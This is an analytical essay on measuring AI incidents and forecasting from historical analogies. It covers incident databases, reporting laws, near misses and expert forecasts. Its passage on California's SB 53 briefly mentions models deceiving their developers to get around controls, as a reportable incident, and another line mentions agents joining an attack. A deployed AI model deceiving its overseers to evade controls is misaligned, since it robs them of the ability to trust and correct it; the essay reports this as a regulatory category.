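Human editors run the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and an editor decides whether it describes an alleged harm or near harm that involved an AI system. Reports of the same event go into one entry. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues counted more than 750 incidents, based on over 3,000 reports, in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). By mid-November 2026, the entry numbers on the database's home page had reached 1828. Some of the newest entries relied on official notices instead of news, including a notice from a Japanese city whose self-driving bus had hit a stone wall.

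The OECD's monitor is automated and collects far more. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process:

1. A news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 groups a day concern AI.
2. Language models read a summary of each group and label it an incident (AI led to harm), a hazard (AI could plausibly lead to harm) or unrelated.
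3. The models then label each article in the group, and the group takes the most common label.
4. Another model compares the summary with the ten most similar entries in the monitor, and either merges it with one of them or creates a new entry.

The OECD gives two figures for how many incidents and hazards its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* records, about 10 a day in one place and 30 in another. The monitor held about 16,133 entries at the end of June 2026 and about 19,438 five months later, an increase of about 22 a day. That may not be the rate of new events, because the OECD has also been reprocessing old entries. It changed its method in November 2024, so an analyst comparing 2023 with 2025 should check that the OECD processed both years the same way.

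### One event, several entries or none

Paeth and colleagues looked for cases that were hard to fit into the database's rules. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm helped officials falsely accuse thousands of families of fraud, and some of their children ended up in foster care. Nobody can say exactly when the harm began or ended. The database has one entry for the scandal, although each family could reasonably have had its own. Repeated failures of one product are also hard to count. Some Tesla crashes have separate entries, while another entry covers a federal investigation into more than a dozen fatal crashes.

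Some harms have no identifiable victim. One entry concerns a finding that YouTube recommended more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. The editors include such cases because the harm may be to society as a whole, but they admit that these are the hardest to compare with other entries. They often can't establish whether the AI system caused the harm or how many people it affected. Compulsory reporting could fill some of these gaps, but not where the company has lost the records.

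The two lists can count similar events very differently. The AI Incident Database has one entry for AI-generated airport videos of voters supporting the Kosovo politician Albin Kurti, and another for airport videos of voters opposing him. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* has a single entry for more than 1,100 deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of people) that circulated during Brazil's 2026 elections. Another of its entries, *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025* (2025), counts a whole year's growth in deepfakes as one incident. The monitor can also split one event into two entries, because it collects articles about an event for only four days and is likely to record later coverage as a new event.

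Many of the monitor's entries describe no harm. One hazard it listed in June 2026 was a camera system that helps German lifeguards spot swimmers in trouble, and in November it listed a speech by the Pope about military AI. The AI Incident Database would probably leave both out. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) explained in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* that reports of risks that hadn't yet caused harm had piled up in the database's queue. They called these "issues" to distinguish them from incidents.

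An analyst therefore has to choose her own unit and recode the entries to fit it. "One person physically injured" works fairly well as a unit because an injury has a date and a victim, but "one disinformation campaign" works badly. For the Hugging Face incident, she would have to decide whether to count one attack or the hundreds of agents that joined it.

### What a rise in reports means

The number of reported incidents depends on three things:

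reported incidents = use × incidents per use × chance that an incident is reported

The most widely cited count appears in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of AI statistics that takes its incident counts from the AI Incident Database. It gives 362 incidents for 2025, 233 for 2024, and fewer than 100 a year until 2022. From a baseline of 100, reports had risen 3.6-fold by 2025.

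Suppose that the use of AI grew fivefold over the same period and that the chance of an incident being reported doubled. These growth figures are only illustrative. Then

3.6 = 5 × (change in incidents per use) × 2

and incidents per use changed by a factor of 0.36, a fall of almost two thirds. The total number of incidents still rose by 80%, because 5 × 0.36 is 1.8. Someone deciding whether to use an AI product cares about the first result. A government deciding how many investigators to hire cares about the second.

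Other assumptions give very different answers from the same 3.6-fold rise.

| Use | Chance of being reported | Incidents per use | Total incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grew fivefold | Doubled | Down 64% | Up 80% |
| Grew fivefold | Unchanged | Down 28% | Up 260% |
| Doubled | Doubled | Down 10% | Up 80% |
| Doubled | Unchanged | Up 80% | Up 260% |
| Grew fivefold | Halved | Up 44% | Up 620% |

The last row is plausible, since a newspaper that covered the first deepfake scam in its town may ignore the fiftieth. The starting figure is also uncertain, because "under 100" is only an upper limit and the editors keep adding older cases, which changes past totals. If the true starting figure was 60, reports rose sixfold, and under the original assumptions incidents per use fell by 40% instead of 64%.

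There is direct evidence that an incident's chance of being reported varies a lot. Daniel Atherton, an editor of the AI Incident Database, told Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, that the rise in recorded incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI. The count also depends heavily on where editors look. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes 148 entries that the database added between May and July 2026. After noticing AI-generated videos about Kosovo's election, he searched the local press and worked backwards. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, which has about 1.6 million people. If editors had found as many cases per person everywhere, they would have added about 77,000 entries. This figure is much too crude to use as an estimate, partly because Kosovo was in the middle of elections, but it suggests that the database contains a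 very small share of what local journalists report. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

"Use" is also hard to define for AI as a whole because robotaxi miles and chatbot conversations have no common unit. The mix of incidents has changed too. Booth reports that since 2023, incidents involving deepfake video have outnumbered those involving self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined. Reports of malicious use have risen eightfold since 2022, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025. An analyst will usually learn more by applying the relation to one product at a time. She can get the miles driven by robotaxis, and police and regulators hear about most serious crashes, so she roughly knows two of the three terms.

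A survey can avoid some of these problems, because the researchers know how many people they asked. Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey asked organisations whether they had experienced AI incidents, and 8% said yes in both 2024 and 2025. Among those, the share reporting three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. So the problem may have worsened at the organisations already affected without spreading to more of the others. But the survey left out China, and organisations don't always know about their own incidents or want to admit them.

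### Counting news

Another way to adjust for growing media attention is to divide the number of incidents by the total amount of AI news. The OECD notes on the front page of its monitor that incidents have become a smaller share of AI coverage even as their number has grown. This is a reason to doubt that the raw totals show AI becoming more dangerous, but it doesn't show that AI is becoming safer, because the share would also fall if newspapers published more articles about AI companies' profits.

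The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) sorted the monitor's reports into 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks and privacy. The share of coverage grew for some themes, rose and fell for others, and declined for the rest. A theme's share can decline even while the number of reports about it grows. If privacy went from 40 of 200 reports to 60 of 600, its share would halve while the number of reports rose by half. The OECD also cautions in its methodology that reported cases are probably only a subset of all cases, and that it doesn't check whether the articles are accurate. The study is therefore good evidence of what the press was paying attention to. By November 2026 the OECD was aptly describing the whole monitor as a "media discourse monitor".

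### Estimating the cases nobody listed

An analyst who has two lists of incidents can sometimes estimate how many are missing from both. Ecologists developed the method to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one list has 300 incidents, another has 200, and 60 appear on both. The first list then contains 60 of the second list's 200 incidents, or 30%. If the second list is a fair sample of all incidents, the first list contains about 30% of those too, so there were about 1,000. In general,

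total = (number on first list × number on second list) ÷ number on both

Together the two lists contain 440 different incidents (300 + 200 − 60), so about 560 are on neither.

This works only if an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Lists that draw on the same newspapers break that condition. Suppose there were 1,000 incidents, but newspapers covered only 400 of them, and both lists used only newspapers. The 300 incidents on the first list would be three quarters of those covered, so the first list would include about 150 of the 200 on the second. The formula would give 300 × 200 ÷ 150 = 400. The analyst would have estimated only the number of incidents that newspapers covered, missing the other 600.

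Other mistakes push the estimate up. If she failed to recognise 15 of the 60 shared incidents because the lists described them differently, she would get 1,333 instead of 1,000. This could easily happen here, because the two lists split and merge events so differently. Specialised lists also raise the estimate, since a database of political deepfakes and a database of car crashes would share almost nothing. The best second list comes from a different kind of source, such as insurance claims or hospital records.

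### What reporting duties add

Companies know about many incidents that journalists never hear of, but they have good reasons to keep quiet. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, points out that if a company writes down the harm its products did, people suing it may obtain the document. He had hoped that companies and governments would build their own databases and share them, but he concedes that this mostly hasn't happened.

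Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that by November 2025 only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted mandatory incident reporting specific to general-purpose AI.

The EU's AI Act includes two duties to report serious incidents. Since August 2025, companies with the most capable general-purpose models have had to report them to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act defines these as incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The other duty covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Wei and Heim described it as not yet implemented, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the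 main rules for those systems. Before using any European count, an analyst should check which systems the reporting duties covered at the time.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. These include deaths and injuries that result from losing control of a model. They also include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to bring out such behaviour. Developers must report this kind of deception even if nobody is hurt, so California may collect some near misses.

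These reporting duties should bring in cases that no newspaper would find, with technical details that journalists rarely get. But most incidents on the public lists, such as scams using a celebrity's face, fall below the reporting thresholds. Outsiders may also see little of what is reported, because California exempts the reports from public-records requests and its first anonymised summary isn't due until 2027.

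A new duty to report can also raise the count without any rise in harm. Suppose 1,000 incidents happen every year and 5% are reported, which gives a count of 50. A new law then requires reports for 200 of the 1,000, and the reporting rate for those rises to 60%. The count more than triples to 160, with 120 reports from the incidents the law covers and 40 from the other 800.

In 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ordered manufacturers to report certain crashes involving driver-assistance systems. Its first summary, in 2022, covered 392 crashes over about ten months, and 273 of them involved Teslas. Tesla had many such cars on the road, but it also received crash data from them automatically, while some other manufacturers relied on customers to report crashes. The agency warned against using the figures to compare manufacturers. An analyst should start a new data series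 whenever a reporting requirement takes effect, and look for trends mainly in outcomes that people nearly always reported even without a requirement, such as deaths.

### Aviation's voluntary reports

Wei and Heim call the American Aviation Safety Reporting System the "gold standard" for voluntary reporting to a body that isn't a regulator. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others use it to report mistakes and dangerous situations. The Federal Aviation Administration regulates them, so it had NASA run the system. NASA can't punish anyone, keeps reporters anonymous, and can offer them some protection from penalties. Wei and Heim argue that learning and assigning blame usually need separate systems, since few people will report their own mistakes to an organisation that might fine them.

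Even so, the programme warns users not to treat its counts as frequencies. People choose whether to report, so the reports aren't a random sample, and many reports of a problem show only a minimum number of cases, not that the problem is common. Suppose one airport produces ten times as many reports of confusing runway signs as another. Its signs may be worse, or a local pilots' union may have encouraged its members to report. The reports are still very useful for learning that a hazard exists and how it arises. If a trusted system with decades of experience can't produce frequencies from voluntary reports, AI databases built from news articles are unlikely to do better.

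### Near misses

Near misses appeal to analysts because they should be more common than disasters. Wei and Heim define them as events that could have caused harm but did not. The AI Incident Database includes some, such as Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. But near misses are even harder to count than accidents, because fewer people report an event when nobody is hurt, and someone has to judge whether harm nearly happened.

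Historians disagree about one of the best-known near misses of the Cold War. From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held an exercise called Able Archer, in which headquarters staff rehearsed the move from conventional to nuclear war. Relations with Moscow were very bad. Two months earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and new American missiles were about to arrive in West Germany. The usual account is that Soviet leaders feared the exercise was cover for a real attack and came close to striking first.

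Some of the evidence for this comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. He reported that during the exercise Moscow sent its stations an urgent telegram that wrongly described an alert at American bases. Since 1981 the KGB had run a programme called RYaN to look for signs of a surprise nuclear attack. American intelligence also detected unusual alerts among Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland, and documents that the State Department published in 2021 describe preparations to arm some aircraft with nuclear bombs. In 1990 a board that advised the US president on intelligence reviewed the episode and concluded that the United States might have inadvertently put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger".

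The historian Simon Miles rejected this account in "The War Scare That Wasn't" (*Journal of Cold War Studies*, 2020), using political, military and intelligence archives from former members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. He argues that Soviet and allied intelligence services followed Able Archer closely and understood that it was an exercise, as it had been in earlier years. RYaN was still at an early stage in 1983, and Miles found no sign that Soviet leaders believed an attack was coming. American intelligence analysts had reached a similar conclusion about Soviet fears in a 1984 estimate, although the 1990 board thought they had been too confident.

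Miles's evidence makes it considerably less likely that Soviet leaders were about to launch. It isn't conclusive, because they might not have told their allies how frightened they were, and many of the most important Soviet files are still closed. The air alerts are harder to dismiss than the telegram, but a cautious commander might arm some aircraft during a rival's exercise without expecting war. Soviet forces may well have taken exceptional precautions while their leaders stayed fairly calm. In that case, Able Archer was a near miss if the term covers any dangerous change in nuclear readiness caused by a misunderstanding, but not if someone must have come close to ordering an attack.

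Removing a disputed case changes a count more when the list is short. In 2014 the British think tank Chatham House listed 13 cases of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002, including Able Archer. Removing one lowers the total by 8%. But if an analyst counts only the gravest crises since 1946, and lists just the Cuban Missile Crisis and Able Archer, removing Able Archer changes her rate from one every 40 years to one every 80. If she gives the usual account of Able Archer a 30% chance of being right, she can count it as 0.3 of a case, as with the disputed AI winter. Her rate is then one crisis about every 62 years.

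She should also ask whether the other cases on her list would still count as near misses if someone examined them as closely as Miles examined this one. Some might not. There may also be close calls in Chinese, Pakistani or Russian files that no historian has seen, so the true number could be higher or lower than the published lists suggest.

Even with an accurate count, an analyst couldn't estimate the chance of war without knowing how close each case came. If each of the 13 near misses had a 50% chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war in all of them would be about 0.01%. If each had a 10% chance, it would be 25%. The record therefore suggests that most of them were unlikely to end in nuclear war, although if one had caused a large nuclear war, there might be no analysts left to count them.

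## Judging whether a past case bears on AI

An accurate history can still be irrelevant to AI, because whatever produced the past outcome may be absent this time. American health officials ran into this problem in 1976. That February a young soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of influenza, and the virus resembled the one that scientists blamed for the pandemic of 1918, which had killed tens of millions of people. Officials feared a repeat, and President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. More than 40 million people had the vaccine before the government stopped the programme in December, after some of them developed a paralysing disorder. The pandemic never came. (Hindsight makes the decision look worse than it was, since the virus could have spread.)

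### A procedure for testing relevance

Richard Neustadt, a political scientist, and Ernest May, a historian, discussed this case in *Thinking in Time* (1986), their guide to using history in government. They advise decision-makers to write down what they know about the present situation, what is unclear and what they only presume, and then to list the similarities and differences between the past case and the present one. In 1976 the similarities to 1918 were the type of virus and the death of a healthy young man. The differences were that only one person had died, the virus had not spread beyond the base, and doctors had antibiotics for the pneumonia that often followed flu in 1918.

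Neustadt and May also recommend asking what new facts would change the group's mind, as a public-health professor did at one of the 1976 meetings. The officials did not pursue the question. If they had answered "no cases outside Fort Dix by late summer", they could have made the vaccine and stored it until they knew more.

The two lists don't show which items matter, and counting them is no help, since one difference can outweigh ten likenesses. An analyst can fix this by starting from the mechanism, meaning the process that produced the past outcome:

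1. State the inference in a sentence and name the mechanism it depends on.
2. Ask whether AI has that mechanism, using evidence about AI.
3. List the likenesses and differences that could strengthen, weaken or replace the mechanism.
4. Say which difference would break the inference, and what she would expect to see if that difference were real.

Ord infers that AI secrets will leak as the bomb's did. At Los Alamos, much of the damage came from scientists such as Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union the bomb's design because he believed in communism. AI researchers are more likely to publish ideas or take them to a rival company when they change jobs. AI secrets may still leak just as fast, but the best evidence for that would be how often researchers move between companies, and the history of Soviet spying would add little.

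### Two answers to "AI is too different"

Critics of historical analogies often say that AI is too different from earlier technologies. According to Hatz, critics of the nuclear comparison point out that AI is software with uses across the economy, that private companies lead its development, that it changes quickly, and that governments disagree about its dangers.

In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), Vermeer, a researcher at the think tank RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and asks what AI would have to be like for each to be a useful model.

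| If AI turns out to be | The closest model is | What happened in that case |
|---|---|---|
| Very dangerous, costly to build, and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor | Nuclear technology | Ten states acquired nuclear weapons, although President Kennedy had feared 15 to 25 by the 1970s |
| Low in risk | The internet | Engineers and companies agreed on open standards, with early government funding |
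| Dangerous but cheap to build | Genetic engineering | Scientists paused some experiments in the 1970s until they had agreed on safety rules |

Vermeer uses encryption as a cautionary example for the last row. The US government tried to control the export of encryption software and failed, partly because it could not stop people from sharing code.

This approach is useful because an analyst can check the conditions. For example, the nuclear model depends on physical things that inspectors can count, such as uranium. AI needs specialised chips, and Hatz reports that few companies make them, which makes control easier. But chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and someone who obtains a copy of a trained model no longer needs the chips that trained it. If people could build dangerous models on ordinary computers, counting specialised chips would not help control those models,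 and the nuclear analogy would fail.

Vermeer has only one or two cases for each set of conditions, so he can't show which conditions mattered. Nuclear inspections may have worked because uranium is easy to track, or because Hiroshima had frightened people. He chose the four technologies mainly because influential people already wanted to copy how governments had handled them, so better analogues may exist. Some of his classifications also depend on the period. He says genetic engineering had no military use, but he explains in a footnote that this describes policy in the 1970s.

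Hatz answers the critics differently, arguing that analogies help even when two technologies are not much alike, because they supply concepts, warnings and policy options. She is right that these are useful, but not all of them support forecasts.

**Concepts** don't support a forecast by themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers won't attack because each could destroy the other, into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". In their version, countries hold back from a race to superintelligence because rivals could sabotage their data centres. Anyone who predicts that this threat will keep the peace needs evidence that rivals could find and disable one another's data centres, which the Cold War can't provide.

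**Warnings** from past failures can support a forecast, but only when AI has the mechanism that caused the failure. If the Baruch Plan failed because it locked in one country's lead, an AI treaty that does the same will probably meet the same objection. Hatz adds that analysts also learn from successful nuclear policies that would not suit AI. Judging that a policy would not suit AI is also a forecast, and it requires knowing why the policy succeeded. For example, someone who predicts that an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency would fail because inspectors can't see software assumes that the agency succeeded by tracking physical material.

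A historical case used to suggest **policy options** doesn't support any forecast. The Baruch Plan can help people discuss an international monopoly over dangerous AI work, but it isn't evidence that such a monopoly would succeed.

### Why electricity took forty years

Economists and AI analysts often cite the electrification of factories as a reason to expect slow change. Thomas Edison opened his first public power stations in 1882. According to a 1990 paper by the economist Paul David, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power in American factories at the end of the century, and the large productivity gains came only in the 1920s. *What Will the "Electrification" of AI Look Like?* gives 1925 as the year electricity reached more than half of American households and factories.

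*New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* summarises David's explanation. A factory's steam engine had turned long overhead shafts, with belts running down to the machines. At first, owners used electric motors to turn the same shafts and gained almost nothing. Later they gave each machine its own small motor, which allowed them to remove the shafts, move into lighter single-storey buildings, and arrange machines in the order that materials passed through them. The gains came from this redesign. David also thought owners delayed because their old factories still made money, and because electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914.

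The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), use this history to argue that AI will transform the economy over decades. They separate the invention of new AI methods from the development of products, people's adoption of those products, and the wider changes needed in organisations and laws. Each stage has its own speed limits, so faster invention doesn't remove the limits on the later ones. Electrification is their example of the last stage. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that they expect slow effects even if AI's abilities keep improving rapidly. They still expect AI to change society profoundly, and compare it with electricity.

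An analyst can test the inference by asking which causes of the delay AI shares.

| What slowed factory electrification | Does AI share it? |
|---|---|
| Owners had to reorganise work to gain much | Yes, in most established organisations |
| Old buildings and machines still made money | Partly, since companies keep old software for years, but nobody needs a new building to use a chatbot |
| Power was expensive and needed new wiring | Mostly not, since users already have the internet and many AI tools are cheap or free |
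| Managers had to work out the new layout themselves | Less so, since AI can help to plan changes and write the software for them |

AI fully shares one cause of the delay David describes, the need for reorganisation, and shares the others only in part. The history therefore supports expecting a delay, but it gives little reason to expect one of forty years. An analyst who applies the forty-year figure to AI is assuming that reorganisation accounted for nearly all of the original delay, which David did not claim.

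Other technologies were slow to raise productivity for other reasons. IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam raised British productivity noticeably only after 1830, partly because the industries that used it were at first a small share of the economy. Office work is already a large share of rich economies, so this cause would delay AI less. Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, calls electrification a good comparison for AI but wants economists to give equal weight to two other episodes. Productivity boomed after the Second World War without a radical new technology, and the boom that computers brought in the 1990s faded early. AI's gains could likewise arrive fairly soon and then fade, a possibility that an analyst would miss by looking only at electrification.

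### What the critics say

In Persuasion's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), the political scientist Yascha Mounk raised one objection with Narayanan. Existing companies may find it hard to reorganise, but entrepreneurs could found new ones that use AI for everything from the start. If those companies took customers from the old ones, the economy could change before most existing organisations had adapted. This difference could invalidate the inference from past cases to AI. It would be visible, because new companies would grow quickly with very few employees while older competitors shrank.

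Narayanan's main evidence against rapid replacement is software engineering, where AI is most capable and people have adopted it fastest. He says AI now writes most code, but the number of software engineers is still growing, perhaps a little more slowly than before. In his account, writing code is only about a third of the job. Engineers also decide what to build, check the result, deliver it to customers and take responsibility for it, and these parts have expanded to fill the time saved. The example counts against the claim that AI replaces workers as soon as it can do their central task. But it also shows that people can hand a large part of a skilled job to AI within a few years, much faster than factory owners replaced their shafts.

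*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out a deeper difference. When machines replaced physical labour, people moved to mental work, and it isn't clear where they would move if machines replaced that too. This is a strong objection to inferring from the Industrial Revolution that displaced workers will find new jobs, but a weaker one to the claim about speed, unless AI also takes over the managerial work of reorganising companies.

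The writer Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly surpasses humans, sees self-improvement as the crucial issue. He argues that AI systems, unlike electric motors, might design better versions of themselves and so advance much faster than any earlier technology. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main obstacles lie outside the systems, so better designs could not remove them. They give the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see the drawbacks. Their argument is a good one for air traffic control, where governments decide what to buy. It applies less to work that a company can do on its own computers without anyone's permission, which includes most AI research.

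Differences from earlier technologies can also make AI slower to affect people's lives. Lambert (2026) argues in *When will average people feel AI's impact?* that AI has given most people no obvious new goods, and that society now resists change more than it did in earlier technological revolutions.

The question from 1976 is harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to answer than any of these objections. They write that a new AI breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, and they call its core almost tautological to people who share it. An analyst should therefore ask them which facts would count against their view. Their claim is about use, so adoption figures ought to provide the answer.

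### What the adoption figures show

Slides by Narayanan report that 40% of American adults use generative AI but that it assists only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. The figures come from an August 2024 survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. They concluded that people had taken up generative AI faster than personal computers or the internet. The same survey therefore supports both sides, because AI reached people far faster than electricity did but they used it for a tiny part of their work.

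The slides estimate that this use raises labour productivity by 0.125–0.875 percentage points. Both figures equal the share of hours spent using AI multiplied by 25%, so the calculation assumes that people get about a quarter more done in those hours. If they used AI for 20% of their hours with the same benefit, productivity would rise by 5%, even without reorganisation.

More recent surveys also show wide but shallow use. Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* (2026) cites a global survey by the accounting firm PwC in which 14% of workers used generative AI daily and 6% used AI agents. Arab News' *The long road to a post-AI world* (2026) reports that 37% of the 1,719 respondents to a 2026 McKinsey survey said AI contributed to their organisation's operating profit. The same article predicts that AI will become as ordinary as electricity by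 about 2040, which is slower than the boldest forecasts but much faster than factory electrification.

The most relevant figures, on reorganisation, appear in Onedio's *Yeni Motor, Eski Fabrika*, a Turkish article on the electricity analogy. It reports that 89% of organisations use AI somewhere but only 6% attribute at least 5% of their operating profit to it. About three quarters of the organisations with strong results had redesigned how they work, compared with about a quarter of the others. David's account of electrification would predict this, but the figures aren't proof. Well-run companies may be better at both redesigning work and making money, and the article takes its numbers from someone else's compilation.

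These surveys are weaker evidence for slow diffusion than they seem. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of seeing such low use in 2025 and 2026 is 90% if AI will take decades to transform the economy and 60% if it will take ten years. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.5, because use would be low at first even in a fast transformation. An analyst would learn more from how quickly the share of work hours grows, and from whether companies founded since 2023 earn more from AI than older ones in the same business.

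*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) calls adoption so far completely normal, because most people wait until a tool is clearly useful and easy to use. That fits the surveys, but it doesn't help settle the dispute over speed, since people could take five years or thirty to learn that AI is useful.

### Do analogies console?

The historian Adam Tooze thinks people choose analogies partly for comfort. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), issue 477 of his newsletter *Chartbook*, he describes how people start out uncertain, turn to history, and settle on a story with a reassuring ending that they don't state. People who compare the present with the age of fascism know that fascism lost, and those who invoke the nuclear arms race know that governments managed it. Tooze doubts that anyone would use these comparisons so lightly if the stories had ended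 in disaster, and he fears that the comparisons lead people to underestimate how new their situation is.

He is describing another kind of selection bias, in which the ending of a story affects whether people use it. His account doesn't fit every case, since the officials of 1976 chose the most frightening precedent available, and many writers on AI risk invoke nuclear weapons to alarm their readers. But one form of the bias is unavoidable, because nobody can cite a technology that destroyed humanity. An analyst can check for the avoidable part by writing down how each of her past cases ended, then looking for one with the same mechanism that ended badly.

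Tooze also rejects the comparison between the AI race and the Manhattan Project, and his reason is a good example of how to use a difference between cases. The government paid for the bomb, whereas investors and lenders are paying for AI. He repeats a colleague's remark that cancelling the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. This difference undermines the inference that a government could stop AI development with as little economic damage as it could have stopped the bomb. It doesn't undermine other inferences, such as the one about leaks, which doesn't depend much on who pays. Although Tooze warns against leaning on precedent, his own argument compares AI with a past case.

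### Discounting a base rate

Once an analyst has judged how relevant a past case is, she can put that judgment into her forecast, using the same kind of weighted average that combined the two counts of AI winters:

P = r × h + (1 − r) × a

where *h* is the historical rate, *a* is an estimate from evidence about AI alone, and *r* is the relevance weight. The weight is the probability that the mechanism behind the historical rate will also control the outcome for AI.

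Suppose she wants the probability that Americans will use generative AI for at least a quarter of their work hours by the end of 2030, about eight years after ChatGPT appeared. She studies 20 earlier technologies and finds that two became that important at work within eight years of reaching the market, so *h* is 10%. (These figures are invented too.)

For *a*, she looks at growth in use. If people used AI for 2% of work hours in 2024 and the share doubled every year, it would pass 25% in 2028. If it grew by 30% a year, it would still be below 10% in 2030. She thinks the faster path somewhat more likely and sets *a* at 60%. After working through the electrification table, she gives the historical rate a weight of one half, so

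P = 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 60% = 35%

| Relevance weight | Forecast if *a* is 60% | Forecast if *a* is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 15% | 11% |
| 70% | 25% | 13% |
| 50% | 35% | 15% |
| 30% | 45% | 17% |
| 10% | 55% | 19% |

When *a* is 60%, changing the weight by ten points changes the forecast by five points, compared with about one point in the AI winter dispute, so relevance is worth arguing about here. If a college would redesign its courses when the probability exceeds 40%, then with *a* at 60% it should do so whenever the weight is below 40%.

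For rare events, a small doubt about whether the historical rate applies to AI has a large effect on the forecast. In the AI Impacts data, a typical technology trend had about a 1% chance of a large jump in a decade. If an analyst estimates 20% from evidence about AI and gives the historical rate a weight of 90%, her forecast is 2.9%, almost three times the historical rate. More than two thirds of that forecast comes from the 20% estimate, though she gave it only 10% of the weight, so she should examine it more carefully than the 1%.

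An analyst can easily abuse the formula by choosing a weight that gives the answer she wants. She should set the weight before calculating the result, and set it separately for each question, since hospitals have more in common with old factories than software start-ups do. She should also check how she arrived at *a*. If she lowered it because earlier technologies spread slowly, she will count that history twice.

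### How such forecasts have fared

The best test so far comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict. It ran a tournament on long-term risks with 169 participants from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT was released. Eighty-nine were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and most of the rest were experts on particular risks. Superforecasters typically start from a base rate and adjust it.

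In 2025 the institute scored the questions whose answers were known, including four on AI milestones. Three of these were about how well AI systems would score on tests of competition mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading comprehension (QuALITY). The fourth was whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

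| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were less accurate on every question. All four outcomes depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so they were not independent, as they would need to be for us to multiply the ratios between the two columns and favour the experts by about 65 to 1. The true figure is probably much closer to 4 to 1, the ratio for the Olympiad question alone.

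These results are a good reason to distrust low forecasts of AI test scores based on how slowly technology usually advances. They don't show that relying on history misled the superforecasters, because the institute did not measure how much weight each person gave to it. The superforecasters may have used the wrong kind of history, and another kind might even have helped them. The best score on MATH rose from about 7% in early 2021 to about 50% by the end of June 2022, as the tournament was starting, so someone who relied on the test's recent scores would have expected fast progress.

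Across all the scored questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, so the results don't show that superforecasters are generally worse. Both groups were too optimistic about some climate technologies, including machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, which means participants did not underestimate every technology.

The four AI questions were also about what AI could do, while Narayanan and Kapoor use electrification to predict how quickly society will change. One forecaster's record suggests that these are separate problems. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published a detailed forecast of what AI would be like by 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say that his predictions about social effects were mostly in the wrong direction, and that he conceded this. They have a stake in the comparison,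 and he is only one person. Still, his record fits the idea that past technologies deserve little weight in forecasts of test scores and more in forecasts of social change.

Nobody has yet scored the claim that AI's effects will take decades, and a proper score is many years away. Narayanan and Kapoor have made a narrower prediction that could be scored much sooner: AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections.

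## What agreed rules would have to contain

Governments and companies have to decide before it becomes clear which analysts drew the right lessons from the past, and two careful analysts can give them opposite advice. An analyst who accepts Haigh's count of one past AI winter would put the chance of another within ten years at 13%, while one who keeps the usual count of two would say 25%. The research institute that wanted a reserve fund if the risk was above 20% would create one on the second estimate but not on the first.

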